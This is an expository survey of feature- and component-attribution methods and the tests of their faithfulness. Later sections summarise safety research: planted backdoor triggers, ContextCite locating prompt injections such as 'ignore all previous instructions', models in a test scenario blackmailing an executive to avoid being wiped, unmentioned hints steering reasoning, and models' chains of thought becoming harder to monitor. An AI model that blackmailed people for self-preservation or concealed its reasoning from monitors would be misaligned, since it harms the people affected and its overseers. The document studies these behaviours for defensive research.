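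*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) argues for scoring groups of features rather than giving each feature its own number. It tests whether the scores of a set of features add up to the change in output when those features are inserted into an empty input. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), inserting either feature alone changes nothing and inserting both raises the output by 1. Separate scores a and b therefore have a total error of |a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|, which is at least 1, while a single score of 1 for the pair has no error. For certain kinds of larger polynomials, the paper finds that the smallest possible error of separate scores grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to reach zero error.

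Grouping solves a problem caused by interactions, but the applicant's problem remains even without them. Inserting income into an empty application raises the output from 0 to 1 under both models, so income's group score would be 1 whether a pay rise helped or hurt her.

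## How the faithfulness of feature scores is tested

Faithfulness is how well a set of scores matches what the model's computation depends on. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the scores look to a person. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, even though a doctor would find a heatmap over the lungs more convincing.

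In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a heatmap's convincing appearance is weak evidence that it is faithful to the model. They compared heatmaps from an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that traces outlines in a photograph. The filter has no access to the classifier, yet its output looked strikingly like the heatmaps of some widely used methods.

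The true importance of each feature to a real network is unknown. Researchers can get around this by planting a known cue in the training data, but otherwise they have to test the scores indirectly. According to Deng and colleagues, no existing test is widely accepted as objective, and different tests often lead to very different conclusions. Most tests remove the supposedly important features and measure the effect. They need a baseline to replace what was removed, so the choice of baseline affects the tests as well as the scoring methods.

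### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher ranks the features by score, removes them one at a time from the most important down, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order. With a good ranking, the output falls early on the deletion curve and rises early on the insertion curve. Researchers usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which is the average output over all the steps.

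The chatbot prompt from the discussion of Shapley values is small enough to work through. The chatbot's output is 1, meaning a dangerous answer, if the prompt contains the question about sleeping pills (A) and at least one of two trigger phrases (B and C).

| Order | Output after each deletion | Average | Output after each insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |
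| B, C, A | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |

Some researchers, including Møller, Ibragimov and Igel in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), subtract the deletion average from the insertion average. The difference is 2/3 for the first order, the best possible result here, and 0 for the second.

The test depends only on the order of the scores, though. Occlusion gave this prompt the scores 1, 0 and 0, and the Shapley value gave it 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both rank A first and tie the two trigger phrases, so both get the best possible result, even though occlusion misses those phrases.

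Removing a pixel from a photograph usually means replacing it with black, grey or the average colour, which makes the photograph look unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this on ResNet-50, a standard image network that labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

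The choice of replacement also affected the results for text in the tests by Liu and co-workers.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal, a procedure they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They compared the methods with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

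Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on three image datasets, at every level of removal. (Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass.) SmoothGrad did no better than random, and applying it to plain or integrated gradients made their results worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the scores.

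Squaring the scores without averaging them made all three basic methods slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only by moving pixels with strongly negative scores up from the bottom, so part of the original failure came from ranking those pixels as unimportant.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, from how much the original model depends on the deleted features to how much useful information remains in the data. Hooker and colleagues justified retraining with artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label. They ranked the other twelve first, as the worst possible explanation would. Without retraining, deleting the twelve quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy, which made the bad ranking seem good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began to delete the informative features. But all 16 features shared a common source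 of noise, and a least-squares model gives weight to the twelve to cancel that noise in the other four. The original model therefore did depend on the twelve, as the test without retraining correctly showed. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that with retraining, as with drop-and-retrain importance, a feature with a near-copy can look unimportant.

A third difficulty is that the erased region can reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap covers the object, so removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves a grey hole on the correct side, and the retrained network can learn to answer from the hole's position. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested for this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network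 only on the black-and-white masks showing which pixels to remove. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

This leak makes the results inconsistent. Removing the least important pixels first should rank methods in much the same order as removing the most important first, but across eight methods the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. Rong and colleagues then filled each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal hard to detect, and the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so they dropped it. Their version, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

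Neither version corrects for a bias towards blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a sign of this bias. With three methods, including integrated gradients, a retrained network kept its accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed, and the methods that did best had smooth maps. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, it did as well as the best methods.

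In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heatmaps with a standard filter that uses neither the image nor the model, so the blurring could not add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

That argument isn't conclusive, because averaging neighbouring scores might reduce noise and give a better estimate from the same information. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Song and colleagues erased half of each bird photograph in the CUB-200 dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with the scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. The rectangle would therefore get a much better ROAR score, even though neither mask contains any information about a model. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each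 method's maps are alongside its score. Their evidence comes from images, and they leave open whether text shows a similar bias.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps by changing the model instead of removing features. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that reflects what the trained network learned should change.

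When the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones, the heatmaps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using gradients at the last convolutional layer. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and its hybrid with Grad-CAM barely changed, even when every layer was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The absolute values of the scores still correlated with the originals, but the correlation between signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so parts of the photograph remain visible in the heatmap.

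Another test used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Nie and co-workers that guided backpropagation recovers the input image and does not reflect how the network reaches its decision.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results depend on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network's map may highlight it, as would a correct map of the trained network. Similar maps are therefore not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right answer was less obvious, such as pairs of photographs with an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. With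 guided backpropagation, the random network's map covered both objects, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. Their evidence consists of example maps, but these are enough to show that the method can respond to training.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. One common measure, structural similarity, depends on whether two maps vary together from pixel to pixel. Two maps of independent random noise do not, so their similarity is very low, and a method that outputs pure noise passes with an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which would help them pass.

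They also point out that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they hid parts of images instead of randomising weights, the ranking of the methods reversed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation substantially outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

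These objections mostly weaken the value of a pass, which shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found in its image experiments that every method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights, so the test does little to distinguish those methods. A map that stays the same under a completely random network still needs explaining. Intact lower layers can't explain it, though a single obvious object in the image might.

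Researchers still use the test on newer networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a vision transformer that produces its own heatmaps. HiT cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Randomising its weights changed the heatmaps considerably, which shows that they depend on the weights. This doesn't establish that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, though the paper takes it as a sign that they are.

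### When methods disagree

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction, so an investigator may not be able to rely on agreement between them in place of these tests. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Almost all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal or against it.

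Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news by topic, they took the 11 highest-scoring words from each method. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words held the same position in both lists. On a table of data about criminal defendants, which had only seven features, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, as did gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the first pair disagreed with the second. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

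How an image is divided into features also matters. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions of photographs, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

In a follow-up study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

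*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) explains mathematically why feature-scoring methods give conflicting scores. It shows that eight of them, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, approximate the model with a simpler function near the input. They differ in which nearby inputs they use (the neighbourhood) and how they measure the approximation's error (the loss). The paper proves that no method can be best in every neighbourhood, and recommends choosing the one that best matches the model in the neighbourhood of interest.

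In the peaked loan model, for example, the best straight line close to the applicant's income has slope −2, while the line from the baseline to the applicant has slope 1. Each line describes the model correctly over its own range, but if a test used only one range, the line for the other range would fail.

A deletion test also uses a neighbourhood of the input, consisting of partly erased copies, so it tends to favour methods that learn from similar copies. This also helps to explain why the hiding test and the randomisation test could give opposite results for guided backpropagation.

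The neighbourhood matters less when the model is simple. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression, a much simpler model. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes treating disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control during training. That may be useful for a new model, but it cannot settle which explanation of an existing model was right. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can be wrong in the same way. For example, if a feature's value and its baseline lie on the same flat stretch of the model's output, occlusion and the gradient both give the feature a score of zero, even when larger changes to it would change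 the output.

### Scores tuned to the test

If deletion and insertion curves define a good ranking, a method could search for the ranking with the best curves, as Ra-NEM by Møller and colleagues does. They freeze the classifier and train a second network to rank the pixels of an image. At each training step, they keep a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replace the rest, and adjust the second network so that the classifier's confidence in its original answer stays high. After training, the second network ranks the pixels of a new image in one pass, about 3,000 times as fast as RISE, which hides many random parts of each image.

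They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, with three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. The scores below are the insertion average minus the deletion average, averaged over the four networks.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 |
| Plain gradients | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM came first on the vision transformer and two of the convolutional networks. On the third, VGG16, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes highlights the wrong part of an image because it predicts a ranking and does not search again for each new image.

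A high score shows that the classifier keeps much of its confidence when the top-ranked pixels stay and a blur replaces the others. The result on new photographs also shows that the second network did not just memorise rankings. But a high score can't show that the curves measure faithfulness, because Ra-NEM is designed to score well on them, whatever they measure. A ranking trained in this way could also exploit any odd reactions the classifier has to blurred or blacked-out images.

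Møller and colleagues checked whether the result depended on how the pixels were removed. On one network, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when the removed pixels were replaced with zeros, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur, and it beat RISE and integrated gradients each time. However, Ra-NEM was trained with all three types of removal, so the check does not show how it would perform with a fourth.

Ra-NEM was also compared with other methods on how much of an image had to be erased before the classifier changed its answer. On ResNet-50 this was 17% with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24% with RISE and 31% with integrated gradients. The erased pixels were again set to zero. Ra-NEM also passed the weight-randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.05 between its rankings before and after the weights were randomised. But the second network takes its input from inside the classifier, so random weights would scramble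 that input whether or not the original ranking was faithful.

Some models have no ideal ranking of features. Suppose an output is 0.5 with feature A alone, 1 with B and C together, and no higher than 0.5 with any other pair. The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no single order gives the best set at both sizes. Møller and colleagues accept that real models often behave like this. They train for good average results across all sizes, and point out that any single heatmap assumes one order for every size.

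None of the models in these experiments was designed to mislead the methods. Deliberate manipulation is also possible, as Sarpong and Commey note in their survey of failures. Researchers have built models whose importance scores hide what the models rely on.

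## Finding hidden cues, triggers and decisive reasoning steps

An investigator who already suspects a cue can usually test it without importance scores, by adding the cue to some inputs and running the model again. Scores would be more useful if they revealed cues that nobody had thought of, and they have sometimes seemed to do so. Ribeiro and co-workers, for example, used LIME, which fits a simple model to partly hidden copies of an input, to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. To test how far such results can be trusted, researchers plant a cue in a model and check whether the scores help people find it.

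### Planted cues in X-rays and photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. For the hand task, they added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of children before puberty. Their other cues were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. To check that a network relied on a cue, they added it to images the network had put in another class and measured how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

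For the hand X-rays, the study then measured the structural similarity between heatmaps, treating scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a flawed network highlights only the tag.

| Method | Tag present: flawed network's map against the ideal map | Tag present: normal network's map against the same ideal map | Tag absent: flawed network's map against the normal network's |
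|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the image, the flawed network's maps highlighted it, but the maps of the normal network, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it to a lesser extent. Plain gradients reversed this order on the dog photographs, where similarity to the ideal map was 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the flawed one. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the tag, even for an investigator who knows where to look. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

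The comparison without the tag simulates an investigator who has only ordinary images and doesn't know what is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods cannot reveal an unknown tag. The evidence is less direct than they suggest, because 0.35–0.39 is weak similarity on their own scale, so three of the methods did produce different maps for the two networks. But a difference between two maps doesn't identify a tag that appears in neither image, and separately trained networks may differ for harmless reasons. An investigator with one suspect network also has no normal copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be effective for unknown cues, but it too evaluates them by comparing models that rely on a cue with models that do not.

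The more practical evidence comes from a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
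|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the flawed network's rating from 4 to 3, which indicates some doubt but not rejection. The training images made people equally doubtful about the normal network. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed network. TCAV scores concepts that the user chooses beforehand, such as "stripes", so it can only confirm a cue that the user already suspects.

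### Planted triggers and synthetic inputs

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. A trigger is a feature that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. Four were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada". Altering one training image in 3,000 was enough for the emoji to work 96% of the time, and the network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The ordinary objects worked 31–43% of the time.

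Casper and colleagues first tested 16 feature-scoring methods on an easy version of the task. They computed heatmaps for 100 photographs that already contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's location. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline, an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other methods did a little better than the edge detector on average, and the rest, including integrated gradients, did not.

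The measure of success may explain part of this result. The correct answer was a filled square, so a map that highlighted only the emoji's eyes would get a low correlation even if the network relied only on the eyes. Occlusion covers whole blocks of an image, so it tends to produce blocky maps that suit a square target. Still, the test was easier than a real investigation, because the methods were given a set of images containing the trigger, which a real investigator would not have.

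Feature synthesis tools do not need such images, because they start from the suspicious answer, such as "bullfrog", and construct inputs that produce it. One tool, robust feature-level adversaries, adjusts the internal activations of an image generator until the generated pictures fool the classifier when pasted into photographs. Casper and colleagues added two variants. One trains the generator itself to produce many such pictures. The other, SNAFUE, searches real photographs for the ones that the classifier represents most like the synthetic pictures.

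The study tested nine synthesis tools with 1,000 people, in ten groups of 100. Each group saw pictures from one tool, or from all nine, and picked the trigger for each of the 12 cases from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools were the adversarial ones, SNAFUE and one way of visualising the output neuron for the wrong answer, but people using any one of them were right no more than half the time on average. No tool worked for triggers that were visual styles. Combining all nine tools gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

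Even this test doesn't show that the tools can discover unknown triggers, because they were given the wrong answer to aim for and the participants only had to recognise the trigger in a short list. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted triggers create unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find.

SNAFUE did find flaws that nobody had planted. In a separate image classifier, pasting a cat onto an envelope made the network answer "carton", and pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle made it answer "tricycle". The researchers searched for ten pictures to paste for each of 5,000 pairs of similar classes. For all but one pair, at least one picture fooled the classifier on at least one photograph, but only 6.9% of the pictures fooled it on at least half the photographs. Scoring the features of existing inputs would not have found these examples, which came from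 searching for inputs that change the answer.

### Scoring the passages of a prompt

With language models, an investigator often has the full suspicious input. A chatbot may have read several web pages before giving a dangerous answer, and one sentence among hundreds may have caused it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence in the context by how much it led the model to a given response. A sentence can cause a response without supporting it, for example when the model misreads the sentence and states something false.

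ContextCite works much like LIME. It deletes random subsets of the sentences, computes the probability p that the model would give its original response to each shortened context, and fits a weighted sum whose weights are the sentences' scores. Every shortened context counts equally in the fit, however much text is missing. ContextCite fits the sum to log(p / (1 − p)), called the logit, rather than to p itself, because a weighted sum can take any value while a probability must be between 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become logits of about −2.2, 0 and 2.2. The fit also includes a penalty on the total size of the weights.

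The penalty, known as the LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero. In one example with 98 sentences, an ordinary fit would need at least 99 runs of the model to determine all the weights, but ContextCite needed 32. Fewer runs are enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, even in a long context.

Like LIME, the method can detect interchangeable trigger phrases that occlusion misses. Suppose the prompt contains a question about sleeping pills (A) and two such phrases (B and C), and the dangerous answer has a probability of 0.9 when A and at least one of the phrases are present, and 0.1 otherwise. Fitting all eight versions of the prompt without a penalty gives A a score of 3.3 and each phrase a score of 1.1. However, a strong enough penalty could remove the phrases from the fit.

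Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on news summaries and two kinds of question answering, using two small models. They deleted the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, similarity in meaning and single deletions. Attention weights came close on one model and did poorly on the other. Both tests delete sentences, as ContextCite does, so they favour it somewhat.

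The result most relevant to safety is about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested handwritten attacks, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and computer-optimised attacks. For both kinds, the injected text got the highest score of any part of the context more than 95% of the time. The investigator did not have to know what the injection said, so this comes closer to discovering a hidden cue than anything in the image studies. However, the investigator must notice that the response is wrong, and the injection has to be in the prompt under study, so the scores cannot reveal a planted trigger that never appears in the investigator's prompts.

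### Resampling written reasoning

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, which is long intermediate reasoning, before they answer. An importance function can score each sentence of it. Deleting a sentence is a weak test of its importance, because the model may write the same thing again soon afterwards. An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This misses early sentences that lead to the answer only through later reasoning.

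In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead score a sentence by having the model continue from the text before it. They generate 100 continuations, each with a new sentence in place of the original. They discard those in which the new sentence means much the same as the original, according to an automatic measure of similarity. They then compare the final answers from the remaining continuations with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

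Suppose a chatbot's reasoning contains the sentence "The user wants a strong dose". The harmful answer appears in 70 of 100 continuations with this sentence, and in 20 of 100 with a different sentence in its place. The original sentence therefore makes the harmful answer more frequent by 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points. With 100 continuations on each side, the 95% margin is about 12 points either way, so an effect of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take 16 times as many continuations.

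Bogdan and colleagues use a different unit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which works for any number of possible answers:

score = sum over answers of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of an answer when a different sentence replaces the original, and q is its share when the original stays. The example gives 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.53. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence makes the harmful answer more or less likely. When there are only two outcomes, the sign of the difference in percentage points shows this.

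They applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt ("Wait, I made a mistake") had higher scores than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. With forced answers, calculations scored highest instead. The calculations matter, but the model usually does them after it has settled on a plan.

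In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started towards the wrong answer, 20, by counting four bits for each of the five digits. In its thirteenth sentence it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion it needed to answer correctly.

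As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 (0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

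The method requires a lot of compute. The average solution was 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens long, so scoring every sentence takes 14,400 continuations, at 100 per sentence. If these average half the solution's length, scoring one solution requires generating about 30 million tokens.

### Blackmail, hints and job applications

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to study misaligned behaviour. In its main scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant reads that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader would naturally take such a sentence to state the model's motive.

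The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and generated 100 continuations per sentence. In the earlier method, a model could bring a deleted idea back several sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and only then compared the answers. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Their average divergence was 0.001–0.003, which is a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes/no outcome near 50%. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

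This is good evidence that the written statements did not drive the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about whether self-preservation did, because the news of the shutdown remained in the prompt and the model could act on it without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues similarly note that their measures do not examine the model's internals.

They also found that the source of a replacement sentence matters. Handwritten sentences urging caution, and sentences copied from other chains of thought, had effects close to zero on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely. A sentence that the model would not have written seems to be like a grey patch on a photograph, and testing with it can make an important step look unimportant.

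A hint can influence a model's reasoning without any single sentence being decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. They picked 40 questions where the hint raised the share of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait" was 30% less common in hinted reasoning, so part of the effect was that the model reconsidered less often. Ranking the sentences by importance would show many small contributions and might give no reason to suspect a hint.

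Macar and colleagues came closer to finding unsuspected reasons in a study of job applications. A model decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, given the same résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The researchers generated 500 chains of thought for each version and continued each one only once from every sentence, rather than studying a few intensively. They grouped similar sentences automatically, so nobody had to list the possible reasons beforehand, and averaged the change in the share of "yes" decisions within each group. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the decision strongly towards "no". In a separate regression comparing Black women with White men, the sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of the name, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the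 eight résumés. The researchers already suspected that the names mattered, so their discovery was how the bias worked.

Macar and colleagues see the amount of computation resampling requires as its main limitation, and think it is better suited to investigating an incident afterwards than to monitoring a model as it runs.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Resampling can score only the reasoning that a model writes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, suggests that written reasoning will cover less of what models do. It examined how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Problem-solving without a chain of thought improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, which means better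 prediction of text after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chain of thought. The study calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026), gives further evidence for the link with perplexity.

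OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the released model's chain of thought already contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

A model that controls its written reasoning could leave out the sentence an investigator would most want to test, so resampling would never score it. Another model might not need written reasoning and could settle on its answer before the first sentence. If the harmful answer then appears in 90 of 100 continuations no matter which sentence the investigator replaces, every sentence gets a resampling score close to zero. Those scores would be correct, and they would be a reason to look for the cause in the prompt or in the model's activations.

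## Scores for internal components

Even when a model reaches an answer before writing anything, it computes that answer from its activations, so an investigator can score parts of the network instead of parts of the text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models completely, but now works more on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because it is concerned about such unwritten reasoning.

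Internal components also have a practical advantage over features, because we can average their scores over many prompts to reduce the noise from any one of them. This works because a neuron, or a direction in the activations, is the same object in every prompt. Averaging the scores of the fifth word in each prompt tells us little, since those words are usually unrelated. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, relied on averaging over prompts in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* when they looked for the internal causes of harmful answers.

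Most large language models are transformers, which represent a text as a list of vectors, one per token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

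### Removing and transplanting activations

Ablation sets a component's activation to a neutral value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers may never receive a zero from that component in normal use. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over a large set of texts.

Activation patching copies in the component's value from another run of the same model. Take the unfinished sentences "The parents" and "The parent", and let φ be the logarithm of the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is". Suppose φ is 3 for the plural sentence and −3 for the singular one. We run the model on the singular sentence, but replace one attention head's activation with its value from the plural run. If φ rises to −1, the head's effect is 2, out of a total difference of 6. In general,

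patching effect = φ(a + δ) − φ(a)

where a is the activation in the run we alter and δ is the change needed to match the other run. The two sentences differ only in the number of the subject, so a head that carries no information about number has the same activation in both and scores zero. The choice of the other sentence does the same job as the choice of a baseline for features.

Each component needs its own run. Scoring a million components on 100 prompts would take 100 million runs, so researchers usually estimate the effects first and patch only a short list. The estimate, called attribution patching, treats φ as a straight line:

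estimated effect = (gradient of φ at a) · δ

If the gradient of φ with respect to the head's activation is 0.5, and that activation is 3 higher in the plural run, the estimate is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while the true effect is 2. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so scoring all the components on one pair of prompts takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Neurons or learned directions

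Neurons are the obvious unit to score, but their scores can be hard to interpret because many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons.

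A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find such directions. It converts an activation vector into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Each number is the activation of one latent, and each latent has a fixed direction. With directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), latent activations of 1 and 2 rebuild the vector

1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

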